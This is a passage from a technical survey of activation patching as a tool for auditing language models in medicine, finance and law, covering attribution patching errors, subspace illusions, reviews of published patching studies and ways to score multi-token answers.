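| Corrupted prompt | Options matched by | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters exchanged | content | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Letters exchanged | letter | 0.94 | 0.72 |
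| Contents exchanged | content | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Contents exchanged | letter | 0.18 | 0.91 |

When the options were matched by letter, the same patch in the Llama model recovered 0.94 with one corrupted prompt and 0.18 with the other. An auditor who tried only one prompt would have reached a very different conclusion about these line breaks depending on which one they used. The Qwen model doesn't show this drop, so we can't assume the result holds for other models. Wong and colleagues also scored only the logit of the correct letter, so a patch that raised the logits of all four letters equally would have counted as a recovery.

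Before these patching experiments, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. Just after the last option, a probe could identify the winning option's position in the list, but not the letter the model would write. Probes could read the letter only in late layers, close to the answer. Patching the part of the activation that the probes used had almost no effect just after the last option, but a strong effect at the final token before the answer. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects an option and later attaches the letter.

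In an audit that offers azithromycin as A and ampicillin as B, changing the patient's allergy changes both the correct drug and the correct letter, so a site near the end of the prompt may only be handling the letter. Swapping the drugs' letters while keeping the allergy the same helps distinguish sites that handle the letter from sites involved in choosing the drug. A site that matters when the allergy changes but not when the letters are swapped is more likely to be involved in choosing the drug.

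### Attribution patching

A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each layer has 1,024 heads, so testing each of them takes 1,024 runs for a single pair. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when each number in an activation changes slightly. The estimate multiplies each rate by the actual difference between the two runs and adds up the results:

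estimated effect = sum of gradient × (clean value − corrupted value)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, with gradients of 0.5 and −1.0, and the clean values are higher by 4 and 1. The estimated effect is 0.5 × 4 − 1.0 × 1 = 1.0. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients, give such an estimate for every component.

The method assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. This can be badly wrong. For example, a slight change in the activation might barely affect a later attention head, while a large change makes that head attend to a different word. The gradient at the corrupted value is then close to zero, so the estimate misses the effect.

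In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with real patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 20% on completing a sentence with the right name and 53% on factual prompts. In all four models they tested on both factual prompts and other tasks, the factual prompts had the largest error. The estimates may also be less accurate in medical audits, which test factual knowledge too, although Zhang and Wang corrupted the factual prompts with a random token and a careful minimal pair might do better.

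Large errors in attribution patching's estimates can hide an important component. One head in GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and so ranked the head 27th. An auditor who patched only the top 20 heads on the estimated list would not have tested it.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They proposed a correction that also accounts for how the gradient changes along the step. On the name task, it reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B to 8%, or to 4% when they divided the step into five parts. On factual prompts it helped much less, lowering the error from 53% to 49% even with five parts.

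A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also warns that the estimate may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The underestimated GPT-2 head had a ratio of 1.32. Because the correction is unreliable for factual prompts, an auditor would do better to run real patches on the flagged components as well as on those with large estimates.

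### Patching only part of an activation

A feed-forward layer has thousands of internal values, and perhaps only a few of them concern the allergy. Some researchers therefore patch a subspace, often a single direction, and leave the rest of the activation as it was:

patched activation = corrupted activation + (clean amount − corrupted amount) × direction

Here, the "amount" is how far an activation extends along the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction by training it until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

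In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors show that such a patch can be misleading even when it succeeds. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number *x* into three internal values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value doesn't affect the output. The second would affect it if it changed, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

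We can patch the run with input 1 from the run with input 5, along the direction halfway between the first and second values. The internal values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output without changing the third value. It uses a difference in the first value, which has no effect, to activate the second, which the network doesn't normally use. The patch therefore only seems to have found where the network stores the number.

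The paper reports a similar result for GPT-2 small and the name task. Patching a direction that DAS found in the feed-forward block of layer 8 removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, while patching the whole block strengthened the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, the remaining part had an effect of only 13.5%. They call this an illusion because the direction has an effect that the block doesn't normally have.

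Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to the third value in the toy network, which does carry the number. Changes to the second and third values that cancel out do not affect the output, and part of the third value's direction lies along such a change. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a sound direction also fails the test. They also point out that the 46.7% effect reversed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant.

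The objection to the test is convincing. The objection about reversed answers is weaker, because several components that each move the score halfway could together reverse an answer. Neither objection explains why one direction should have a much larger effect than the whole block that contains it. The two sides share an author, Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

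Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a more general explanation. If we split an activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. In the toy network, the third value and the misleading direction each contribute +4, and the remaining perpendicular direction contributes −4. The total is 4, exactly the change from 1 to 5. Patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only when the other parts have a combined effect of the opposite sign. The larger effect doesn't make that part a cleaner representation of the concept.

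Training can favour parts of a vector that move the score further than the whole vector does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction that DAS learned in the final vector moved the score three times as far as replacing the entire vector, which already reproduces the clean run. DAS had been trained to make the new answer more probable. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole vector instead, most of the excess disappeared.

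*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches the residual stream, as Makelov and co-authors recommend, and doesn't choose subspaces for their effect on the output. The second precaution seems more important, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects in the residual stream too. An auditor who uses a learned direction should at least patch the whole activation at the same place and report both results.

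### When no patch restores the answer

The auditor has to rule out a faulty patch before concluding from a null result that the model spreads a computation over many components. A study of correct and incorrect answers shows the need for this check.

For *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport and added either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each. He then copied the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the logit of the correct token recovered. In LLaMA-2 13B, average recovery was about zero at every layer. In Mistral 7B, it reached 0.32 on the questions where a superficial cue favoured the wrong answer, but recovery varied widely between questions. Marín concludes that no single layer restores the correct token in these two models. He leaves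 open whether the process is spread over many layers or sits in one place that the method missed.

However, the experiment as described should have given a recovery of 1 at every layer. The two runs differ only in their last token, so their activations at all earlier positions are identical. Copying the residual stream at the last position therefore turns the incorrect run into the correct one, even at the first layer, where it amounts to changing the token. A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, did show values around 1 at every layer, but Marín excluded the model, attributing the result to a coding error, partly because he considered recovery at the first layer impossible. Some of its averages were too high, up to 1.38, so its patch was probably faulty too.

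This argument would not apply if the patched runs used the whole-sentence example answers printed in the study, because the runs would then differ at many positions. Otherwise, the values near zero point to a problem with the patch. Until someone has checked the code, the result is not evidence that the computation is distributed.

A null result from a small patch is more informative when a larger patch at the same place works. Wu and colleagues looked in GPT-2 small for the information about which name comes first. A direction trained on the combined attention output of layer 8 changed the answer as intended in about 48% of cases, while directions trained on single heads never did. This suggests that the heads carry the information together. But counting changed answers misses partial effects, so the logit difference might still have shown that some heads contribute much more than others.

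## What have such audits found in medicine and other high-stakes fields?

Researchers have published few activation patching studies on high-stakes questions, and most are about medicine. The technique requires access to a model's activations, so nearly all of the studies use models that anyone can download.

### Where a model takes in the drug class

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* is the study closest to the amoxicillin example. It uses two-option questions in which changing the drug group reverses the correct answer. The groups come from a list kept by the US National Library of Medicine.

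The researchers first tested five models. BioGPT answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and the other four scored between 86% and 92%. The researchers then patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a Llama model further trained on biomedical text. They measured normalised recovery of the logit difference but did not report how many pairs they used.

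Patching the residual stream had an effect at the tokens of the drug group's name, in the first ten of the model's 32 layers. Part of this result follows from the design, since only the changed words can have an effect before the first layer. The experiment also shows that patching the name does little after about ten layers, presumably because attention heads have already moved the information to later positions.

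Patching tokens in the middle of the drug group's name had the strongest effect. Meng and colleagues had found that the last token of the subject mattered most for general facts, and the researchers suggest that drug groups may involve a different circuit. A simpler explanation could be that both names in their example, "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents", end in the same word. The activations at "agents" start identical, so patching them can have an effect only after attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. Testing pairs of names with different last words would help to distinguish the two explanations.

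The researchers also patched the feed-forward layers. Restoring a single layer had very little effect, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. Early layers again mattered most at the group's name, where the average maximum effect was 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the last token of the prompt. These effects are large, but each required restoring feed-forward layers across almost a third of the model.

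The researchers got a different result when they trained probes to tell apart opposing drug groups, such as stimulants and depressants of the central nervous system, using 300 prompts for each group. Before the first layer of the Llama model, probes on single tokens were right 63% of the time for this pair and 52% for a pair of adrenaline-related groups. When the researchers summed the vectors of all the tokens in the name, accuracy rose to 100%. They conclude that the meaning of a drug group is spread over several tokens and is already present before the first layer.

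The probe results are weak evidence for that conclusion. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is. All the prompts for a group contain the same name, so the summed vector is essentially the same for all of them, and the probe only has to distinguish two fixed vectors. It would do equally well with two meaningless names. Single tokens gave poor results because the words "central nervous system" appear in both names and the model reads them before it reaches "stimulants" or "depressants", so their activations can't show which one is coming.

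The patching results support the claim that, in two-option questions, these models process the drug group in the early layers, at the tokens that name it. They don't show where a model retrieves the fact that ergotamine is a vasoconstrictor, because both prompts offer the same two compounds.

### A patient's gender and race

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* uses patching to change the patients that a model invents. The researchers gave OLMo-7B-Instruct ten prompts asking for a short case description and ran each prompt 100 times per disease. Women made up 94% of the invented patients with multiple sclerosis and 98% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. In US studies, women make up about 76% and 64% of real patients with these diseases.

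To find where the model represents gender, the researchers ran the prompt "The patient is Male" and saved the feed-forward output at the word "Male" in each layer. They then copied it into the same layer of the vignette prompt, at one token position at a time. These prompts are not a minimal pair, since they have almost nothing in common. The score was also different from the logit difference:

rewrite score = (probability of "Male" after the patch − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

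For example, if a patch raised the probability from 6% to 53%, the score would be 0.5, half of the largest possible increase. Across six diseases for which the model invented too many female patients, the score was highest at the last token of the disease's name in layer 18.

The researchers then generated 1,000 complete vignettes per disease with this patch. Copying the activation unchanged was ineffective, but multiplying it by two or more made every patient male. In their example, "Ms. Sarah Johnson" became "Mr. John Smith", who had the same main illnesses. The text remained fluent, judging by how well another language model could predict it.

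The researchers describe gender as "highly localized", but they had to double the activation to control the patient's gender, and the model may never produce an activation that large when it reads ordinary text. The experiment shows that someone can control the patient's gender from this location, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally determines gender there.

A further test suggests that the patch does carry a general representation of maleness. The researchers took the patch from the word "prostate" in a vignette prompt about prostate cancer, instead of from the word "Male". After scaling, this patch also made all the patients male. It also worked outside medicine, on sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", which the model had continued with "she". The researchers chose a scaling factor of 5 using 20 sentences and tested it on 26 others, where it changed the gender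 in all but one.

Race was harder to locate than gender. The model invented mostly Asian patients for hepatitis B and mostly Black patients for sarcoidosis. Patches affected race at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20. Patching a single layer changed fewer vignettes than it had for gender, even with scaling, and patching up to 11 neighbouring layers together worked best. The researchers conclude that information about race is more dispersed. This seems plausible, but they tested race on only two diseases, and a wider patch will often have a larger effect whatever information it carries.

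After testing the model on invented patients, the researchers gave it 1,000 clinical notes and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women than in men. Patching gender influenced the model's answers. In the paper's example, a male patch changes "Yes" to "No".

The researchers give two reasons for patching activations instead of writing the patient's gender or race into the prompt. Models can have biases that do not appear when a prompt states the demographic group, and they can often infer a patient's race from notes that never mention it.

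However, a changed answer alone is not evidence of bias. *Compared to What?* (2026) shows that harmlessly rewording a medical question can change a model's answer just as swapping the patient's gender does. The paper repeats an earlier study that found racial differences in models' recommendations for treating pain, and adds harmless rewordings as a baseline. For four of the five significant demographic effects, the rewordings had a significant effect too. Patching also needs a baseline. Before attributing a changed depression answer to gender, an auditor should patch in an equally large activation from an unrelated word and check how often the answer changes.

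### Medical questions before and after fine-tuning

Hospitals and companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. In an undergraduate thesis, *Unveiling Biomedical Question Answering Pathways in Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) examined how fine-tuning changes which components matter in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The task was PubMedQA, in which a model answers research questions using the abstracts of scientific papers. Wang kept only questions answered "yes" or "no" and fine-tuned the model on about 211,000 artificial examples.

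Wang analysed 100 questions with edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient estimate of attribution patching to the connections between components. The corrupted prompt left out the abstract, so the analysis was a search for components that help the model use it.

Fine-tuning raised the average logit difference from 0.61 to 2.17, or from odds of less than 2 to 1 to almost 9 to 1, but accuracy rose only from 63% to 67%. The thesis attributes part of this pattern to training data in which "yes" was the more common answer, which gave the model a strong tendency to answer "yes". Before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 55% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and, as the reported averages imply, about 77% of those whose answer was "no". Afterwards, it correctly answered 99% of the "yes" questions and about 13% of the "no" questions.

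An average logit difference can hide such a change. The reported scores imply that about 62% of the correct answers were "yes". If a model raised the logit of "yes" by 2 on every question, its average logit difference would increase by about 0.5 without any gain in medical knowledge. Reporting separate averages for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would reveal the problem.

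The scores also conflict on whether the fine-tuned model makes better use of the abstract. Removing the abstract lowered the average logit difference by 0.23 before fine-tuning and by 0.73 afterwards, which Wang takes as a sign that the model had learned to use it. But removing it lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points before fine-tuning and by only 3 afterwards, because the fine-tuned model answers "yes" to nearly everything and can do that without the abstract.

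Wang compared the 100 most important connections in each model and found that only 17 were the same. The connections involved 55 attention heads in one model and 56 in the other, with 28 in common. Every feed-forward layer except the last appeared in both sets. Wang suggests that feed-forward layers provide a stable core while attention heads adapt to the task.

That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is limited. The method only estimates the effect of each connection, and Wang recommends checking the estimates with real patches. It would also help to compare two samples of 100 questions in the same model. If those shared only 20 or 30 connections, we could infer little about fine-tuning from an overlap of 17. Another difficulty is that the corrupted prompt omits the abstract. Wang filled the gap with padding tokens, so the abstract's tokens have no real counterparts.

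*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) maps several areas of medical knowledge by layer. It uses four methods, including activation patching of one layer at a time. For patching and two of the other methods, the maps highlight layers that score above the 75th percentile. Any set of scores has a top quarter, so these maps can highlight some layers even when all of them matter about equally. An auditor using the maps would also need to look at the size of the effects.

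### Two studies in finance

Patching studies in finance are even rarer, and the two main examples differ greatly in quality. In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024), Golgoon, Filom and Kannan of Discover Financial Services, a US credit card company, asked GPT-2 small whether a lender had broken US rules against discrimination. Their clean prompts described a man with a credit score of 600 who qualified for a loan of $80,000, and a woman with the same income and a score of 800 who qualified for only $40,000. The corrupted prompts replaced the woman with a second man, so the case no longer involved gender discrimination.

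There were only four pairs, and the two prompts in each differed just in the first man's name. The logit difference between "Yes" and "No" averaged 0.09 on the clean prompts and −0.12 on the corrupted ones. A difference of 0.09 corresponds to 52% for "Yes" and 48% for "No" if we count only those two answers. The model therefore had almost no preference for patching to locate, and the small gap between the clean and corrupted averages makes normalised recovery unreliable.

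The patches had the largest effects at the woman's name, "She", the word "gender" and the end of the prompt. The name and pronoun are among the words the researchers changed, so an effect there is unsurprising. The pairs also unintentionally differed in the order of the names, since the clean prompts mention "Mary and James" near the end, while the corrupted ones mention "James and Joe".

Golgoon and colleagues name several attention heads as important, including head 7 in layer 10, which supported the right answer in the patching experiment. In an analysis of eight other prompts, the same head was among those that pushed hardest against the right answer. The two results don't strictly contradict each other because the methods differed, but they give an auditor little reason to rely on this head's role. They present their work as a first step and recommend testing larger models and prompts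 with larger logit differences.

*Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) is a much stronger study. Liu and Liu asked models whether to buy or sell a company's shares and measured the probability of "sell" at a fixed place after the company's report. For each of 12 US companies, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a risk, such as a loan condition that the company might soon breach, and compared its effect with that of neutral paragraphs of equal length.

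The main model was the 9-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3.5. In a 2,000-token document, the disclosure raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. When the researchers added unrelated text to lengthen the document to 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, the disclosure had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph. The model still answered correctly for all 12 companies when asked directly what the document said about the risk, even at 128,000 tokens. An audit that tested only whether the model could find the information would have missed the failure.

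This model can carry information from the disclosure to the decision in two ways. Its attention heads can draw on the earlier text directly, as in other language models. Some of its layers also keep a running summary, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each token. Liu and Liu swapped this summary between two documents that were identical except for the disclosure.

In a noising experiment, the model read the document with the disclosure but received the summary from the neutral document, and about 65% of the disclosure's influence disappeared. In the reverse, denoising experiment, the model read the neutral document, which did not contain the disclosure, but received the summary from the document that did, and about 44% of the influence appeared. Both effects were in the expected direction for 10 of the 12 companies.

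To measure how much of the change came from the swap itself, the researchers also ran a sham test, in which they swapped summaries between two neutral documents. This should have changed nothing, but it moved the score 37% as much as the real removal did, though in no consistent direction. The real removal had a larger effect than the sham for 11 of the 12 companies, so the summary does seem to carry the disclosure.

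Attention mattered about as much as the summary. Preventing every attention head from attending to the disclosure removed 44% to 48% of its influence, after subtracting the effect of the same intervention on neutral text. Blocking only the few heads that attended to it most changed nothing, probably because other heads could take over. The shares for attention and the summary don't have to add up to 100%, since each feeds into the other during processing.

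These results identify two routes through the model but not a particular layer or head. They also depend on the type of model, since many language models have no running summary of this kind.

### Law and emergency advice

The fair-lending prompts of Golgoon and colleagues are about as close as published patching work comes to a legal question. The most detailed recent audit of legal judgments, *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used a different technique. It hid different combinations of phrases in descriptions of court cases, measured how the score of the judgment changed, and calculated which phrases, alone or together, supported the judgment. In four models, more than half of the effects came from phrases or combinations that legal experts and volunteers had marked as poor grounds for the judgment, such as a death that another defendant had caused. This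 method shows which parts of the input a judgment depends on, whereas activation patching also shows where in the model that dependence arises.

Research on emergency advice has a similar gap. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase about the patient's background, such as their housing or insurance, to an emergency case and instructs the model to ignore such details. It then compares the model's urgency rating with its rating for the original case. This paired design measures only the model's prediction, not its activations. The version with the phrase also contains an extra block of text, so a neutral phrase in the same place would help to show whether the content or the added text itself caused a change. Another triage study, *Interpretability without actionability*, does intervene on activations, but mainly to correct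 the model's errors.

### What the studies have in common

The table lists the main patching studies. Wang's results come from the gradient approximation, and the others from real interventions.

| Study | Models patched | Test material | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OpenBioLLM-8B | pairs of two-option questions, number not reported | A or B |
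| *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* | OLMo-7B-Instruct | ten vignette prompts, 1,000 clinical notes | vignette, or yes or no |
| Wang | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, before and after fine-tuning | 100 research questions | yes or no |
| Golgoon and colleagues | GPT-2 small | four pairs | yes or no |
| Liu and Liu | Qwen3.5, 9B base version | reports of 12 companies | buy or sell |

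These models have at most about 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, whose activations outside researchers can't see. Size can change the result considerably. When Liu and Liu tested a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the disclosure raised the probability of selling by 10.5 percentage points in a short document and still raised it by 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. They did not patch that model, so nobody knows whether it carries the information in the same way.

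Most of the answers are a single word or letter. The vignettes are longer, but the researchers scored them mainly on one attribute of the patient. Bahador's study of epilepsy questions used whole phrases as answers, which made its scores hard to interpret.

Most of the prompts also follow templates, which keep the tokens aligned. Wang's research questions are more varied, but as a result their token positions don't match. Clinical notes and company reports are closer to what professionals give a model. None of these studies patched a model while it answered a member of the public describing a problem in their own words.

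## What goes wrong when the answer has several tokens?

Most of the studies above scored a single word or letter, but safety advice usually takes a phrase or a sentence. Suppose a user writes that their chest has hurt badly since this morning, and the auditor wants to compare "Call emergency services now" with "Call your doctor next week". Both answers start with "Call", so the logit difference at the first answer token is the logit of "Call" minus itself, which is zero for every prompt and after every patch, whichever answer the model is more likely to give. Normalised recovery is then zero divided by zero.

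The auditor could add "Call" to the end of the prompt and compare "emergency" with "your". That comparison covers whom the user should call but not when, because "Call your doctor now" and "Call your doctor next week" don't differ until the fourth word.

Scoring only the first token of an answer is reasonable when that token determines the rest. *Reason to Rote* (2025) does this in its reasoning tasks, partly because earlier research had found that models predict the first token of a name about as accurately as the whole name. The same may be true of drug names, except where two of them start with the same token, but the first token of a sentence of advice generally doesn't determine the rest.

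### Late negation and competing wordings

A negation near the end of an answer can reverse the part that matters. For example, "You can take ibuprofen with paracetamol, but not with warfarin" and "You can take ibuprofen with paracetamol, and also with warfarin" are identical up to the comma, so a score taken before the comma contains no information about the warning. The second answer is dangerous because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin.

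Correct answers can also compete with each other. "Call emergency services", "Call 911" and "Call an ambulance" all give the right advice, but the model divides its probability among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes this problem using the words "computer" and "PC". Suppose a model gives "Call emergency services" a probability of 15%, "Call 911" 25%, "Call an ambulance" 20% and "Call your doctor next week" 30%. An auditor who scores only the first and last would report that the dangerous answer is twice as likely as the safe one, even though the three safe wordings have a combined probability of 60%, twice that of the dangerous answer.

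*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which this competition can't change the preferred answer. The total probability of all other strings must be smaller than the gap between the two highest-scoring answers on the auditor's list. In the example, the other strings have 55% and the gap is only 15 points, so the preferred answer could change. If the two listed answers had 70% and 20%, the other strings would have 10% and the gap would be 50 points, which meets the condition.

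The condition is useful for short answers, but a full sentence almost never meets it. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 70%, the whole sentence has a probability of less than 0.1%. An auditor can add up the probabilities of several correct wordings, which is practical for emergency numbers but not for paragraphs.

Another option is to measure a patch's effect without choosing answers. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logit difference is poorly defined when a question has several valid completions, and describes an alternative based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It can compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without a patch, whatever the tokens are. But it doesn't show which tokens gained probability. A patch that moves probability from "911" to "an ambulance" can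 score as highly as one that moves it to "your doctor", and only the second concerns a safety auditor.

### The epilepsy study

In Bahador's study of epilepsy questions, CLAP (Causal Layer Attribution via Activation Patching) scores a long answer by averaging the logits of its tokens at a single position, after the appended answer. But the probability of an answer depends on how likely each token is given the text before it: "Increased" after the question, then "seizure" after "Increased", and so on. Because CLAP takes every logit from one position, listing the same tokens in a different order would give the same average, and a "not" would count as just one more token wherever it stood.

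The reported recoveries also contain arithmetic errors. The table shows the recoveries recalculated from Bahador's scores using the study's stated formula for normalised recovery.

| Patched layer | Corrupted score | Clean score | Patched score | Reported recovery | Recalculated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feed-forward layer | −0.34 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 56% | 70% |
| "Convolutional" layer | −1.463 | 0.126 | −0.090 | 13.6% | 86.4% |
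| Final output layer | 0.97 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 100% | 100% |

For the feed-forward layer, the formula gives (0.43 + 0.34) / (0.76 + 0.34) = 0.77 / 1.10, or 70%. The reported 56% matches 0.43 / 0.76, which leaves out the corrupted score. For the "convolutional" layer, the study divided the distance from the patched score to the clean score by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted scores. The result, 13.6%, is the share the patch did not recover, so the patch recovered 86.4%.

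This correction reverses one of the study's conclusions. Bahador took the low figure as a sign that the convolutional layer handles low-level features that contribute little to reasoning, but by the study's formula this layer recovered more than the feed-forward layer. The two layers may be of the same kind. GPT-2 has no convolutions in the usual sense, but a widely used version of its code labels ordinary layers "Conv1D", and the dimensions in the study, 768 by 3,072, are those of the first half of a feed-forward block.

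The clean and corrupted scores also differ between the first two rows, even though both rows use the same question and the same pair of answers. One model should produce the same scores for the same text, so comparing the two recoveries is risky until someone explains the difference.

The 100% recovery for the output layer is correct but uninformative. This layer's output is the logits, so copying it from the clean run reproduces the clean score for any question, even in an untrained model. The study describes the patch as replacing the layer's weights, but both runs use the same weights, so swapping them would have recovered 0%. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how models judge logical arguments, leaves out the last block of layers for a similar reason.

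The 100% came from patching the output layer on a question about a definition, and the lower figures came from patching elsewhere on a question about an association. Patching the output layer would have given 100% for the association too, so these figures don't support Bahador's conclusion that the model stores definitions in one place and spreads associations over many layers.

### The sequence margin

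The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 after token 1) + log P(token 3 after tokens 1 and 2) + …

Teacher forcing gives all of these terms in one run. The auditor feeds the model the prompt followed by the fixed answer and records the probability of each answer token at the position just before it. The sequence margin is the sum for the correct answer minus the sum for the incorrect one. Here are invented numbers for the chest pain example.

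| Answer | Log-probability of each token | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services now | −0.2, −0.7, −0.1, −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Call your doctor next week | −0.2, −1.2, −0.1, −3.0, −0.1 | −4.6 |

The margin is 3.1, or odds of about 22 to 1. Both answers start with the token "Call", which adds −0.2 to each sum and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so the identical first tokens are no longer a problem.

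An auditor who reported only the total would also miss how much each token contributes to it. "Emergency" leads "your" by only 0.5, or less than 2 to 1. Most of the margin comes from "next", which is unlikely after "Call your doctor". The model may therefore be almost as likely to recommend calling a doctor today as calling an ambulance.

The calculation needs log-probabilities instead of raw logits, because the softmax total, Z, cancels only between tokens in the same distribution. The model computes one distribution after "Call emergency" and another after "Call your", each with its own Z. When both answers are one token long, the sequence margin equals the ordinary logit difference.

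Normalised recovery is calculated as before, with margins in place of logit differences. Suppose changing "chest" to "knee" in the corrupted prompt lowers the margin from 3.1 to −2.9. The auditor patches one activation in the prompt, runs the model on both answers with the same patch, and gets a margin of 0.1. Recovery is (0.1 + 2.9) / (3.1 + 2.9) = 0.5.

If we patch the prompt, we don't have to align two answers of different lengths. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, handles unequal lengths by truncating the longer text and copying activations position by position. In the example, that would copy an activation from "services" onto "doctor" and leave "week" with no counterpart.

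In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) used the sequence margin on models that read images as well as text. The models had to give the exact value of one bar in a chart. A number can take several tokens, so the researchers scored the complete number. They redrew each chart with the bar one axis step taller or shorter, then copied activations for part of the original image into the run on the redrawn one.

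Patching the activations for the area around the top of the bar, where the two charts differed, gave an average recovery of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.94 in InternVL3.5-8B. Patching those for the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49. We would expect this pattern if the score works, though the unchanged part still had a considerable effect, perhaps because the image encoder had already mixed information from neighbouring areas.

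Niu and colleagues also used the margin to test whether one site's effect depends on another site. They swapped two entries in the chart's legend, which shows which bars belong to which series. In the Qwen model, restoring the activations at the legend gave a recovery of 0.97. Recovery fell to 0.54 when they also reset the activations at the series name in the prompt at a later layer, but only to 0.93 when they reset those at the bar's category name instead. The legend's effect therefore depends partly on the later activations at the series name.

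These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers kept only pairs that both models answered correctly, and the answers were short whole numbers, so length hardly mattered.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that almost all research on the internal workings of models uses single-token outputs, and it proposes two ways to extend the analysis to longer answers. The first, teacher forcing, measures a patch's effect on each token of a fixed answer. An auditor can compute this exactly, but the method is limited because it assumes that the model has written the earlier tokens correctly. The second compares the probabilities of all the answers that the model might write. This requires averaging over the model's own answers, which quickly takes too much computation as they get longer.

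### Long and short answers

Adding up log-probabilities puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token can only lower the sum. Many researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens, but this can reverse the result. Suppose the correct answer has four tokens with log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, and the incorrect answer is a single token with −1.0. The incorrect answer has the higher sum (−1.0 against −1.5), but the correct answer has the higher average (−0.375 against −1.0).

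| Answer | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, four tokens | −1.5 | −0.375 |
| Incorrect, one token | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The sum favours the incorrect answer by 0.5, while the mean favours the correct one by 0.625.

The sum gives the probability of writing exactly these words, which is 22% for the correct answer and 37% for the incorrect one. The mean favors the long answer because its later tokens are easy to predict. Once a model has written the beginning of a long drug name, the remaining tokens are nearly certain, and each of them raises the mean without being evidence about the choice of drug.

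Averaging can also make an important difference look small. If the two sentences about warfarin have 12 tokens each and differ by 3.0 in total, the mean margin is only 0.25.

Researchers have tried other corrections. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared the plain sum with two of them on multiple-choice tasks in several languages. One divides by the number of characters. The other, pointwise mutual information (PMI), subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question:

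PMI score = log P(answer after the question) − log P(answer alone)

PMI removes the advantage of phrases that are common everywhere. It measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, not how likely the model is to give that answer.

In one comparison, two scoring set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. The set-ups differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the reversal to length correction alone. Dividing by the number of characters had only a small advantage overall, winning 55% of its comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues judged scores by how well they tracked training, for instance whether they rose steadily, so even a clear winner might not be the best score for a safety audit.

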